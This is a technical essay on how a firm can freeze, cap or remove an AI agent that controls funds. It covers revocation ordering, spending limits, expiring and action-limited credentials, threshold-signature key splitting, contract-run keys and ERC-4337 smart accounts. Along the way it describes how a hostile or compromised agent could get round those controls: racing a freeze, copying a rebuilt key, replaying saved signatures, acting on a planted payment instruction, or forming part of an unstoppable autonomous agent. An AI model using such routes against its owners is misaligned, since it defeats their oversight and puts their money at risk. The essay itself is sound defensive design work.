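The proof uses a deny list to reach consensus. Each of the *k* processes writes a proposal, presents a proof for the same agreed entry and then revokes that entry. It keeps presenting proofs for the entry until one fails. By the anti-flickering rule, no later proof for the entry can succeed, so the record of valid proofs can no longer change. Every process then reads the same record and applies the same rule, such as adopting the proposal of the lowest-numbered process listed.

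Only these *k* processes have to agree. Frey and colleagues give the example of Sovrin, an identity system in which the issuer of a credential can revoke it. Each check involves only a user and a verifier, so agreement between those two would be enough, but Sovrin stores revocations on a ledger that all its machines must synchronise.

The number *k* counts the processes that can present proofs and doesn't depend on how many managers can revoke. If only one process can present proofs, *k* is 1 and no agreement is necessary, because that process only has to be consistent with itself. But anti-flickering doesn't determine when the first proof fails. Frey and colleagues require only that a revocation take effect eventually, so a finite number of proofs may still succeed after it. This guarantee is weak for a firm whose agent is emptying an account, because the agent may make more transfers before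 the revocation takes effect.

*Auditable Shared Objects* (Attiya, Fernández Anta and colleagues, 2025) defines a stricter version, the immediate deny list, in which a proof fails if and only if a revocation came before it. The paper builds this list from memory cells that record who has read them. To revoke, a process writes "false" in its own cell. To present a proof, a process reads the other processes' cells and succeeds if they all still contain "true". The reading records show which proofs came before the revocation. If *n* processes can both revoke and present proofs, the immediate deny list has consensus number *n*.

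### Why a freeze has to be put in order

Neither paper discusses freezing an account, so the next step is an inference. Suppose that one agent can pay from an account and one person can freeze it, and that a payment succeeds if and only if there is enough money and no freeze came before it. The agent and the person can use this account to reach consensus:

1. Each writes a proposal in a memory cell.
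2. The agent tries to pay out the whole balance. The person freezes the account and then reads the balance.
3. If the balance is zero, the payment came first, and both adopt the agent's proposal.
4. If the money is still there, the freeze came first and the payment can't succeed. Both adopt the person's proposal.

Adding a reliable freeze therefore raises the account's consensus number from 1 to at least 2, so the account needs agreement that payments alone did not require.

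Without consensus, a firm can still freeze an agent's payments, but less reliably. Suppose a payment in a broadcast system needs signed acknowledgements from 67 of 100 machines. Once 34 correct machines have received a stop order and refuse to acknowledge anything more from the agent, no new payment can reach 67. But a payment that some of them acknowledged earlier may or may not go through. Consensus would settle whether it does, but without it the firm can't predict when it will find out.

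Guerraoui and colleagues propose that the owners of a shared account run the consensus on the order of its payments themselves, which is safe as long as more than two thirds of them are correct. The protocol in *CryptoConcurrency* (Tonkikh, Ponomarev and colleagues, 2022) needs consensus only when simultaneous payments would together overdraw the account, and each account's owners can choose how to reach it, even by a phone call between two people. However, the protocol assumes that the owners trust each other, and if one of them is corrupt, the others lose all of its guarantees.

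A firm freezing its own agent is in that position. The account has two users and one of them is misbehaving, so only half are behaving correctly, not more than two thirds. The firm and the agent therefore can't settle the order between themselves, and someone outside the account, such as a chain's validators, has to do it.

The blockchain Sui makes a similar distinction in practice. According to Sui's *Object Versioning*, a coin or other object with a single owner can use a "fastpath", where the sender names the exact version to spend. Consensus must assign the versions of objects that several parties can change. In a post about its newer protocol, Mysticeti v2, Sui describes a fastpath without consensus as its original design, and its documentation now steers developers towards objects that consensus orders.

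Sui also lets the issuer of a regulated token keep a deny list, and stores the list in a shared object, a type of object that needs consensus. Sui's *Currency Standard* specifies that an address can't send the token from the moment the issuer adds it to the list. The address can still receive the token until the next epoch, which may be about 24 hours away.

### How far the theory carries over to real networks

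Consensus numbers are defined in a model where shared memory is reliable and processes fail only by crashing. Frey and colleagues note that these numbers have no direct counterpart for machines that exchange messages, but can still indicate which machines need to agree.

In the crash model, single-owner accounts work no matter how many processes have failed, but this is no longer true with Byzantine processes. *Tame the Wild with Byzantine Linearizability* (Cohen and Keidar, 2021) proves that if more than two processes may be Byzantine, payments built from ordinary memory cells work only if a majority of all processes are correct. In the proof, a group of Byzantine processes pays a coin to one recipient, resets its memory cells to their original contents and pays the same coin to someone else. Processes that were idle in the meantime have no way to distinguish the honest recipient from the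 other.

A system can therefore need a quorum even when it doesn't need consensus. Cohen and Keidar also assume that reliable memory is available, and building it from machines that exchange messages again requires that fewer than a third of them be faulty.

On Ethereum or a Tendermint chain, the distinction gives the agent no advantage, because payments and revocations go through the same ordering. It could matter on a system where payments skip consensus and freezes don't. If a payment takes half as long as an operation that needs consensus, as in the best case that Guerraoui and colleagues measured, an agent could start a payment after its owner sent the freeze and complete it before the freeze took effect. This too is an inference, but it suggests that an agent's money should be kept in an account whose transactions the system orders, even if payments from it are slower.

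### One key on several chains

Validators order only their own chain's transactions. Many blockchains have copied Ethereum's account format, so one private key can control an account at the same address on each of them. A revocation on one of these chains is not part of the transaction order on the others.

If the firm uses smart accounts, it has to send a separate revocation to every chain where a contract accepts the agent's key. If the agent has a raw key, which nobody can revoke, the firm has to move the money out of the account on every chain and pay each chain's fee. Anyone holding the key could still spend any later deposit.

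Suppose the agent's key controls $50,000 on one chain, $30,000 on a second and $20,000 on a third. Emptying the first two accounts doesn't protect the $20,000 in the third. It may even put that money at greater risk, because the ledgers are public and whoever controls the agent may be watching. The firm would do better to sign all three transfers in advance and send them together.

### How much an agent can spend first

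Agreement on order establishes which transaction came first, but it doesn't ensure that the transaction to stop the agent comes before the agent's own. ERC-20, the standard interface for tokens on Ethereum, has a well-known weakness of this kind. A token owner can approve someone else to spend up to a certain amount of the owner's tokens. Suppose an agent has an allowance of 100 tokens and the owner wants to reduce it to 50. If the agent spends the 100 just before the change takes effect, it then gets a new allowance of 50 and can take 150 in total.

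*Groundhog* (2024), a design for a faster smart-contract system, avoids this by having owners add to or subtract from an allowance instead of replacing it. If the agent has already used up its allowance, subtracting 50 gives it nothing more to spend. *Resolving the Multiple Withdrawal Attack on ERC20 Tokens* (2019) looks for a remedy within the existing standard, on the condition that spending up to the initial allowance always counts as legitimate. Under either approach, an agent whose spending is processed before the owner's change can still take the original 100.

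The owner can control the size of the loss. Let *D* be the time from the agent's first bad payment until the revocation takes effect. *D* includes the time taken to notice the problem, decide to revoke, sign the revocation and get it into a block.

Without a spending cap, *D* hardly matters, because a single transaction can move the whole balance. If the account's rules let the agent spend an average of *r* dollars per minute, plus a burst allowance of *b* dollars that it can use all at once, then

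loss ≤ *b* + *r* × *D*.

When Ethereum switched to staked validators in 2022, it adopted a schedule of one block every 12 seconds and 32 blocks per epoch. On that schedule, a block normally becomes final about 13 to 19 minutes after it appears. The other delays in the table are assumptions for a firm that has staff on call and lets its agent spend 100 dollars per minute, with a burst allowance of 1,000 dollars.

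| Step | Time | Most the agent can spend in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the bad payments | 10 minutes | $1,000 |
| Deciding to revoke | 5 minutes | $500 |
| Signing the revocation | 2 minutes | $200 |
| Getting it into a block | 12 seconds | $20 |
| Reaching finality | 16 minutes | $1,600, only if the chain drops the block |

Before the revocation enters a block, the firm can lose at most 2,720 dollars, which is 1,720 dollars plus the burst allowance. Without a cap, it could lose everything in an account holding 100,000 dollars. Smart contracts apply the new rule before the block is final, so finality adds to the loss only in the rare case that validators abandon the block containing the revocation. A cautious firm might still plan for a loss of 4,320 dollars.

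People cause nearly all of the delay in this example. Halving the time between blocks would save 10 dollars, while halving the time it takes to notice the problem would save 500. That can change if the chain is congested or someone is censoring the revocation, because there is then no fixed limit on how long the fourth step takes.

The burst allowance is easy to underestimate. A cap of 500 dollars per day averages 35 cents per minute, but if the limit resets at midnight, an agent can spend 500 dollars at 11:59 p.m. and another 500 two minutes later. Caps on separate keys also add up. A cap helps little against a loss that nobody notices, because *D* keeps growing. At 500 dollars per day, an agent that pays a fraudster for two months costs the firm about 30,000 dollars.

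### Authority that expires unless renewed

An owner can grant a key authority for an hour at a time, rather than indefinitely, and renew it while all is well. The owner stops the agent by not renewing. In Frey and colleagues' terms, a renewal resembles an addition to an allow list: if it arrives late, the agent has to wait, but no money is at risk. The owner doesn't need to get a revocation recorded before the agent's next transaction, because the ledger already contains the rule that will end the agent's authority. The system needs a shared clock instead, and a blockchain can supply one, since each block carries a time that a contract can compare with the expiry time.

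To revoke a key, the owner must be able to reach the validators when something goes wrong. Renewing a key requires the owner, or a server acting for the owner, to be available all the time.

If the firm loses its internet connection, it can't send a revocation, so a permanent key keeps working. A key that must be renewed every hour stops within the hour, even if the agent has done nothing wrong and its payments are urgent. Censorship has the same effects. A third of the validators on a Tendermint chain can keep a revocation off the chain indefinitely, but they can't extend a permission that has expired, and blocking its renewal would only stop the agent sooner.

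When everything works, expiry takes longer than revocation to stop the agent. In the table's example, the firm needs 15 minutes to notice the problem and decide, and the agent's permission may have just been renewed for another hour. The agent can then spend for 75 minutes and lose up to 8,500 dollars, including the burst allowance. Ten-minute permissions would reduce this to 3,500 dollars but would require 144 renewals per day. Using both methods makes sense, because the agent's authority then ends at the revocation or the expiry, whichever comes first. Neither helps if a server renews the permission automatically without checking what the agent has been doing.

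A cap gives people time to investigate an alarm before stopping the agent, which matters because stopping it on a false alarm costs money. Suppose that stopping a healthy agent costs the firm 2,000 dollars in missed business, and that five more minutes of investigation would settle whether the alarm is real. With the cap of 100 dollars per minute, and the burst allowance already spent, waiting risks 500 dollars. Stopping the agent at once is worthwhile only if the probability *p* that the alarm is real satisfies 500*p* > 2,000(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 80%. Without a cap, waiting risks the full 100,000 dollars, and the firm should stop the agent if *p* is above about 2%.

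### Limiting the number of actions

A fast agent can take many actions before even a short-lived permission expires. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares this to a problem in computer hardware, where several processors keep private copies of the same data and may go on using a copy after the original has changed. Similarly, an agent may keep acting with a revoked credential if the services it uses rely on an old copy of its permissions. Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, proposes limiting each credential to *n* actions, after which the agent must request a new one from a central authority, which refuses if it has revoked the permission. The agent can then take at most *n* unauthorised actions, however fast it works, whereas under a time limit the number grows with its speed.

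Parakhin tested four methods in a simulation that advances in ticks, or units of time. The authority could notify all agents at once, agents could check their status at intervals, or their credentials could expire after a fixed time or a fixed number of actions. Each method ran ten times in each of three scenarios, for 120 runs in all:

- **Sales:** One agent updates customer records 100 times per tick, and the authority revokes its credential at the start.
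- **Bank:** Ten agents pass permissions down through three levels. Each acts in about half of all ticks, and the authority revokes the permissions at tick 100.
- **Burst:** Five agents work normally until tick 50, when behaviour changes to 12 actions per tick. A monitoring program notices and triggers the revocation.

The table gives the average number of unauthorised actions.

| Method | Sales | Bank | Burst |
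|---|---|---|---|
| Notify all agents | 500 | 14.9 | 108.0 |
| Check at intervals | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Time limit | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Action limit | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

The action limit was clearly best only in the sales scenario. Notifying the agents did better in the bank scenario, and frequent checks did better in the burst scenario.

The largest gaps depend heavily on the settings. In the sales scenario, the time limit was 60 ticks and the action limit was 50, so the 120-fold difference is 100 × 60 divided by 50. A time limit of 6 ticks would have cut it to twelvefold. In the burst scenario, credentials lasted 3,000 ticks but the simulation ended after 300, so no credential expired. The simulation confirms Parakhin's formulas more than it predicts what would happen in a real company. The central result doesn't depend on the simulation, since an agent with *n* actions left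 can't take more than *n*.

For an agent that handles money, limiting the number of actions is useful only if the size of each action is also limited. Fifty payments of up to 500 dollars could cost 25,000 dollars, and a single unlimited payment could empty the account. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could pick the *n* most damaging actions. The limit also applies to each permission separately, so ten agents with 60 actions each could take 600 actions in total.

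More frequent checks add more overhead. If renewing a credential takes one tick, Parakhin puts the overhead at 2% for a limit of 50 actions and 10% for a limit of 10. An action limit also lets a slow agent hold an outdated permission for a long time before using it up. In the bank scenario, the longest-held outdated permission lasted 37 ticks on average under the action limit, compared with 10 when the authority notified everyone. An owner can cover both fast and slow agents by limiting both actions and time, for example to 50 payments or one hour, whichever comes first.

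## Dividing a key between agent and humans with threshold signatures

Spending caps and expiry dates need a smart contract or a service to enforce them. A threshold signature scheme can restrict an agent even in a raw-key account, which has no rules of its own. The agent holds one share of the key and can't sign unless enough holders of the other shares help. Allen and colleagues count blockchain developers among the earliest widespread adopters of this kind of cryptography, and wallet companies sell it as "MPC" (multi-party computation).

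### Splitting a secret

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret number among *N* holders so that any *t* of them can recover it, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. A firm could split a key into three shares, any two of which are enough to recover it, and give one each to its agent, its own server and a backup device in a safe.

Suppose the secret is 5. The firm picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line *y* = 5 + 3*x*. The arithmetic wraps around at 13, as the hours on a clock do at 12. (Real schemes wrap around at a prime number that is often 78 digits long.) The agent's share is the height of the line at *x* = 1, which is 8. The server's share is the height at *x* = 2, which is 11. The backup's share is the height at *x* = 3, which is 14 and wraps around to 1.

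Two points determine a line, and the secret is the line's height at *x* = 0. The agent and the server compute it as 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. The server and the backup compute 3 × 11 − 2 × 1 = 31, which wraps around to 5. The multipliers depend only on which holders take part, so they can be public.

On its own, the agent knows only that the line passes through height 8 at *x* = 1. For each possible secret from 0 to 12, exactly one line passes through that point, and all 13 secrets are equally likely. More computing power wouldn't help the agent, because its share doesn't narrow down the secret. To require three shares, the firm would use a parabola instead of a line. To require *t* shares, it would use a polynomial of degree *t* − 1.

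Shamir's method is good for storing a key but awkward for signing with one. If the holders rebuild the key on some machine each time they sign, that machine briefly holds the whole key. If the machine belongs to the agent, the agent can copy the key the first time and sign without the others from then on.

### Creating a key that nobody has seen

The same problem arises when someone creates the key, because whoever chose the line knows the secret. If the agent's machine generated the key and then handed out shares, it may have kept a copy. If the firm split a raw key that the agent had been using for months, every old copy still works.

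Distributed key generation avoids this. Each holder picks a random line, privately sends the other holders their points on it, and adds the points it receives to its own. Suppose the agent picks 2 + *x*, the server 7 + 10*x* and the backup 9 + 5*x*. The sum is 18 + 16*x*, which wraps around to 5 + 3*x*. The agent adds 3 from its own line, 4 from the server's and 1 from the backup's to get its share, 8. The key is 5, but no holder has computed it.

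A dishonest holder could send the others points that don't lie on one line. To prevent this, the holders use an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together. Multiplying a fixed public point *G* by a number is easy, but no one has publicly shown a feasible way to recover the number from the result. Each holder multiplies *G* by each of the two numbers that define its line and publishes the results, which the others use to check the points they received. The holders can also calculate the public key, *P* = *k*·*G*, from these results.

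### One FROST signature

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024, RFC 9591) specifies FROST, a threshold scheme for Schnorr signatures. It standardises signing but leaves the method of distributed key generation open. The only key generation method it describes, in an appendix, uses a trusted dealer, so a firm can follow the RFC exactly and still have a machine that once held the whole key.

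An ordinary Schnorr signer picks a random number *r* and computes *R* = *r*·*G*. It then computes *h*, a hash (a short fingerprint) of *R*, the public key and the message, and finally *z* = *r* + *h* × *k*. The signature is the pair (*R*, *z*), and a validator checks that *z*·*G* = *R* + *h*·*P*. Because *z* is a sum, several holders can each compute part of it. If the agent wants to make a payment with the server's help, they proceed as follows:

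1. **Commit.** Each holder *i* picks two random numbers, *dᵢ* and *eᵢ*, and sends *dᵢ*·*G* and *eᵢ*·*G* to a coordinator, which may be one of the holders.
2. **Read.** The coordinator sends everyone the message and the full list of these commitments. The server now sees the payment and decides whether to continue.
3. **Bind.** Each holder hashes the message, the list and its own identity into a factor *ρᵢ*. Its random contribution becomes *rᵢ* = *dᵢ* + *ρᵢ* × *eᵢ*. Everyone can compute the joint *R* from the commitments, and then *h*.
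4. **Sign.** Each holder computes *zᵢ* = *rᵢ* + *h* × *λᵢ* × *sᵢ*, where *sᵢ* is its share and *λᵢ* is its multiplier from Shamir's method.
5. **Combine.** The coordinator adds the parts to get *z*.

With the shares from the example, suppose the random contributions are 7 for the agent and 11 for the server, and *h* is 3. The agent computes 7 + 3 × 2 × 8 = 55, which wraps around to 3. The server computes 11 − 3 × 11 = −22, which wraps around to 4. The two results add up to 7. A single signer with the whole key would have computed 18 + 3 × 5 = 33, which also wraps around to 7.

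The *FROST Interactive Explainer* points out that the resulting signature is indistinguishable from a regular Schnorr signature. Validators therefore can't tell which holders took part, or even whether there was more than one. If the firm wants to know later who approved a payment, the server has to keep its own log.

The second random number in step 1 defends against a holder that opens many signing sessions at once. In simpler schemes, such a holder could choose its commitments after seeing everyone else's and combine the answers into a signature on a message that nobody approved. The factor *ρᵢ* prevents this by tying each answer to one message and one list of commitments.

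Holders must also never reuse their random numbers. If a server signs three times with the same pair of random numbers, the agent gets three equations in three unknowns, one of which is the server's share. This can happen without a bug in the signing code, for instance if an administrator restores the server from a snapshot that contains unused random numbers.

### Why ECDSA is harder

Ethereum's raw-key accounts use ECDSA signatures, so a FROST signature doesn't work there. An ECDSA signer multiplies the key by the inverse of a secret random number. In a threshold version, both numbers exist only as shares. Adding two lines gives another line, but multiplying them gives a parabola, which two holders' shares can't determine. The holders therefore exchange encrypted intermediate values and prove to each other that these are well formed, which takes much more code than FROST.

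In 2023 security researchers disclosed serious flaws in several widely used threshold ECDSA libraries. Broadly, the code omitted or weakened the checks that holders of key shares needed to make on each other's messages. A malicious holder could send malformed values and, after enough signing sessions, work out the rest of the key. An agent that holds a share could do the same, and so could an attacker who takes over the agent's machine and obtains its share.

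In some of the attacks, the attacker learned a little about the key from each failed session, so a server that retried after every failure would eventually reveal it. Refusing to sign anything after a suspicious failure is safer, but it lets a faulty agent halt the firm's payments at any time.

### Refusing, cheating and staying silent

FROST is unforgeable, which means that a group of fewer than *t* holders can't sign a message, so the agent can't pay without help. FROST isn't robust, because a robust scheme would produce a signature even if some of the chosen holders were silent or faulty. If the server commits in step 1 and then disappears, the session fails and the coordinator has to start again with another holder.

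If a holder sends a wrong answer in step 4, the coordinator can identify that holder by checking the answer against the holder's commitments and a public version of its share, a property called identifiable abort. This doesn't settle what to do about a silent holder, which may have crashed, refused, or have a slow connection. ROAST, a method published in 2022, runs several FROST sessions at once so that any *t* willing holders eventually produce a signature.

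Robustness makes it harder for a firm to stop its agent, because when one holder refuses to sign, the software automatically looks for another. An agent with *a* shares needs *t* − *a* other holders to sign, so refusals stop it only if fewer than *t* − *a* other holders are willing.

### Blocking the agent and recovering the money

Let *N* be the number of shares, *t* the number needed and *a* the number the agent holds. Let *c* be the number of other shares that have fallen into the hands of the agent or its attacker. Two conditions determine what the firm can do:

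- The agent's side can't sign alone if *a* + *c* < *t*.
- The honest holders can move the money to a new account without the agent if *N* − *a* − *c* ≥ *t*.

Together these conditions require *t* to be at least *a* + *c* + 1 and at most *N* − *a* − *c*. Such a *t* exists only if *N* ≥ 2(*a* + *c*) + 1, so the honest holders must have a majority of the shares. The table covers the case where the agent holds one share.

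| Scheme | Other shares compromised | Can the agent's side sign? | Can honest holders move the money? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-2 | 0 | Yes | Yes | A race |
| 2-of-2 | 0 | No | No | Blocked, but the money is stuck |
| 2-of-3 | 0 | No | Yes | Blocked and recoverable |
| 2-of-3 | 1 | Yes | No | The agent's side controls the money |
| 3-of-5 | 0 or 1 | No | Yes | Blocked and recoverable |
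| 3-of-5 | 2 | Yes | No | The agent's side controls the money |

The 1-of-2 scheme is no better than giving the agent a raw key and keeping a copy. The 2-of-2 scheme requires both the firm's share and the agent's share for every transfer. The firm can therefore block any transfer, but if the only copy of the agent's share is destroyed, the money can never be moved again.

If *u* of the honest shares are unavailable, the requirement rises to *N* ≥ 2(*a* + *c*) + *u* + 1. A 2-of-3 scheme with a broken backup device fails this test and behaves like a 2-of-2. With five shares, one of them the agent's, the firm could set *t* at 2, 3 or 4. The agent needs only one accomplice if *t* is 2, and losing one honest share leaves the money stuck if *t* is 4, so 3 is the sensible choice unless one of these dangers is much greater than the other.

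More than two thirds of validators must be correct, but a correct majority is enough among the holders of key shares, because they don't have to agree on a single history. One group of holders may sign a payment while another signs a transfer of the same money, and the validators then decide which comes first.

The formulas count shares, but security depends on how many independent people or machines an attacker has to defeat. If three of five shares are stored in the same cloud account, one stolen administrator password raises *c* by 3.

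### A freeze that needs no transaction

If the server stops answering and the backup stays in the safe, the agent can't sign anything new. The firm doesn't have to send a transaction or wait for a block. This works on every chain where the key controls accounts, because the agent needs the server's help for every signature.

In the earlier example of a capped agent, the firm could lose at most 2,720 dollars before its revocation entered a block. If the server enforces the same limits, the firm can switch it off without signing a revocation or waiting for a block to record it. The maximum loss falls only to 2,500 dollars, though, because the firm still needs 15 minutes to notice the problem and decide to act.

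Refusing to sign doesn't invalidate signatures that already exist. An agent that acts as coordinator receives the finished signature and can save it for later. On Ethereum, each transaction carries the account's next serial number, and validators accept each number only once. A saved payment with number 41 stays valid until a different transaction uses that number. In a 2-of-3 scheme, the server and the backup can sign a competing transfer with the same number, and whichever transaction the validators put first takes effect. In a 2-of-2 scheme, the server can't sign a replacement without the agent, so the agent can still use the saved payment as long as the account holds money.

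Many firms will want the server to approve routine payments automatically, since an agent that waits for a person each time isn't much use. The server then counts towards *c* for any payment that fits its rules. This effectively gives the agent's side two shares, enough to sign in a 2-of-3 scheme. Unlike a stolen share, the server can be turned off by the firm, but until that happens, protection depends entirely on how good the rules are. A person who approves 200 requests a day without reading them gives no more protection than automatic approval, and a signature share can't prove that a person was involved.

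### Replacing the shares

Resharing replaces all the shares of a key without changing the key. In the example, the server and the backup want to remove the agent. Each picks a random line with height 0 at *x* = 0, and they exchange points and add them to their shares. If the two lines add up to 6*x*, the server's share goes from 11 to 23, which becomes 10, and the backup's goes from 1 to 19, which becomes 6. The new shares lie on the line 5 + 9*x*, so the secret is still 5.

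The agent's old share of 8 isn't on the new line. Combined with the server's new share, it gives 2 × 8 − 10 = 6 instead of the key, 5, but combined with the server's old share, it still gives 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. If the agent or its attacker finds the old 11 in a nightly backup, they can reconstruct the key. Removal therefore works only if the agent and any attacker can reach fewer than *t* old shares between them, including the agent's own.

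Herzberg, Jarecki, Krawczyk and Yung introduced regular resharing in 1995 under the name proactive secret sharing. They wanted to stop an attacker who breaks into one machine after another over several years and eventually collects enough shares. In their scheme, the holders generate new shares and delete the old ones at the end of each fixed period. The attacker must then obtain *t* shares within a single period, because shares stolen earlier become useless. The scheme requires an honest majority of holders in every period, the same condition as for blocking and recovery.

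It is hard to ensure that everyone has deleted their old keys. Kuznetsov and Tonkikh (2020), in *Asynchronous Reconfiguration with Byzantine Failures*, study a related problem, in which one group of servers replaces another. They describe an "I still work here" attack, in which a client that has been offline may contact the old group, which an attacker now controls, and believe its answers. If messages can take arbitrarily long, no method can ensure that every replaced group deletes its keys, because that would require solving consensus.

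Their solution uses timestamped signatures, made with a private key that its holder can move forward in time but not back. At least a quorum of the old group must move its keys forward before the new group takes over. Clients never use a group that failed to do so. An ordinary blockchain account has no comparable protection, because validators only check a signature against a public key, and resharing leaves that key unchanged. Anyone who holds enough old shares can still sign a valid payment years later.

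Kuznetsov and Tonkikh also require a request to change servers to carry signatures from a quorum of the servers or from a quorum of administrators named in advance. A shared key needs a similar rule. Otherwise, an agent could gain the whole key by persuading *t* holders to reshare it with a group the agent chose.

Resharing without the agent takes at least *t* honest holders, the same number as moving the money. It is therefore impossible in a 2-of-2 scheme, and a firm that suspects its agent is hostile should usually move the money to a new key. Resharing is more useful when the firm wants to keep the address, perhaps because customers pay into it or the account owns other contracts. It also covers every chain at once and incurs no transaction fees.

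Removal works differently with an on-chain multisignature, where a smart contract stores a list of signers, each with their own complete key, and the number who must approve a payment. To remove the agent, enough of the other signers approve a transaction that deletes its key from the list. Once that transaction is on the chain, any remaining copies of the agent's key can no longer approve payments. The drawbacks are that validators on every chain the firm uses must accept the change, and outsiders can see who the signers are. A contract can also include a way to resolve a deadlock, such as a rule that lets the firm withdraw the money after 30 days without the agent's approval.

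### Networks that sign on a contract's orders

Two blockchains, the Internet Computer and NEAR, offer threshold signing as a service to smart contracts. A contract requests a signature on a message, and machines that hold shares of a master key produce it together. The signature can authorise a payment on another chain, such as Bitcoin or Ethereum. Each contract has its own key, which the machines derive from the master key and the contract's identity, so one contract can't sign with another's key.

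An agent that uses such a service holds no key share, so *a* is 0 in the formulas. But it can still get any signature it wants if the contract requests whatever the agent asks for and the machines sign whatever the contract requests. The power to refuse a signature lies in several other places.

If the contract has a pause function, whoever controls it can stop the agent immediately. Anyone who can replace the contract's code can also stop the agent. On the Internet Computer, a contract has "controllers" who can stop it or install a new version, and on NEAR the holder of a full-access key to the contract's account can do the same. The author can give up these powers, after which no individual can change the contract.

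The network's governance can still intervene. On the Internet Computer, people who have locked up tokens vote on proposals, which can change the machines' software, move machines in and out of the group or act on a single contract. An ordinary proposal has needed a majority of the votes cast and yes votes from at least 3% of all voting power. In NEAR's design, the operators of the signing machines vote on changes to the group and to the contract that receives signing requests, and a change passes when its votes reach the group's threshold. Such votes can take days, which is too slow to stop an agent that can empty an account in one transaction.

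Finally, the operators could refuse to sign on their own initiative. If 30 machines hold shares and 20 must sign, any 11 can block a signature. The operators would have to modify their software to do this, since the standard program signs every valid request. However, 20 colluding operators could also sign with any contract's key without an order from the contract. The agent's owner therefore has to trust the operators to refuse in an emergency but not to act on their own at other times.

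Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with decentralisation, and call for research on which such threats are realistic. A contract that nobody can change, with a key that only the network can use, is one component of such an agent. If someone switches off the model that sends the contract instructions, the money stays where it is unless the contract accepts instructions from someone else.

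### If the mathematics fails

A threshold scheme protects the money only if nobody can compute the private key from the public key. Someone who could do that wouldn't need any shares, so a 3-of-5 scheme wouldn't stop them from moving the money.

That assumption came into question on December 2, 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the warning the next day. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that the discovery was new and valid but that there was "no immediate threat", and he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He declined to identify the affected algorithms.

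Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on December 5 that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the new US standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies didn't say in the statement whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

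The NSA may have given a clue in its technical advice, where it tells operators to look for the EdDSA signature scheme and for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, notes that the document doesn't say anyone has broken an algorithm. But Bitcoin and Ethereum accounts, and many threshold wallets, use a 256-bit curve instead of P-384 or P-521. None of the five curve options in the FROST standard uses those two curves either.

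Cryptographers disagree about how much to infer from the list. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, replies that the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384, so it would make the same choice with or without a new attack. *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (EconoTimes, December 8, 2026) reported that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography, but that the finding doesn't establish a breach of Bitcoin.

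The Ethereum Foundation, which funds much of the research on Ethereum, issued a narrower warning on December 6. It now considers the curve BN254 insecure even against ordinary computers. Privacy applications use this curve in compact proofs that a transaction is valid. *Is Ethereum Quantum Resistant?* (Daodu, 2026) reports that, according to the foundation, money in ordinary wallets is unaffected and its owners don't need to do anything. None of these sources reports that anyone has forged an account's signature.

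If the curve behind account signatures did fail, resharing wouldn't help, because the public key would stay the same. The firm would have to move its money to an account that accepts only a different kind of signature. Valsorda notes that authentication in general is secure only once vulnerable keys are no longer accepted, so an account that accepted either old or new signatures would be as weak as the old ones. Daodu reports that Ethereum's account signatures still need upgrading to resist quantum computers, and that the foundation's target of the end of 2027 is not a firm deadline.

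Validators' votes are signatures too, and Ethereum's use pairing-based cryptography, which is also on the NSA's list. An attacker who could forge these signatures could fake a quorum without controlling any validators, and could frame honest validators for double voting.

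## Wallets controlled by a smart contract

A threshold scheme restrains an agent before anything reaches the chain, where validators could see it. A smart account instead puts the limits on the agent in an on-chain program that validators run each time the agent tries to spend. Whether anyone can stop the agent depends on which functions that program has and who may call them.

### One payment, step by step

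Suppose the firm's agent has a session key that may pay three named suppliers in a stablecoin, up to 500 dollars a day, until 6 p.m. The agent wants to pay one of them 300 dollars. Smart accounts on Ethereum commonly follow a standard called ERC-4337, which OpenZeppelin, a publisher of ready-made contract code, describes as widely adopted. Ethereum's *ERC-4337* sets out this sequence:

1. **Request.** The agent writes a "user operation", a message containing the account's address, a serial number, the call it wants the account to make and the fee it offers. It signs a hash of the message with the session key. The hash covers the identity of the chain, so nobody can replay the message on another one.
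2. **Bundling.** The agent sends the message to a bundler, a machine that packs user operations into an ordinary transaction. The bundler first simulates the next step and drops any operation that fails it.
3. **Validation.** The transaction calls a shared contract, the EntryPoint, which asks the firm's account whether the operation is valid. The account checks the signature and looks up what this key may do. Here it finds that the call is a stablecoin transfer, the recipient is on the list and 300 dollars fits within the day's limit. It also returns the times between which the key is valid, and the EntryPoint rejects the operation outside them.
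4. **Execution.** The EntryPoint calls the account a second time. The account calls the stablecoin's contract, which moves 300 dollars from the firm's balance to the supplier's.

ERC-4337 fixes this sequence but leaves the rules about recipients and amounts to the account's author.

If a planted instruction leads the agent to try sending 5,000 dollars to a stranger, validation fails even though the signature is genuine. A dishonest bundler could include the operation anyway, but the EntryPoint would skip its execution, so the firm doesn't have to trust bundlers with its money. Bundlers can ignore the firm's messages, but anyone can run a bundler, including the firm.

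The EntryPoint validates every operation in a bundle before it executes any of them. If the account checks the daily limit during validation but records spending only during execution, two payments of 300 dollars in one bundle can both pass a limit of 500 dollars, because the first has not been recorded when the second is checked. To prevent this, the account has to record the spending during validation or check the limit again at execution.

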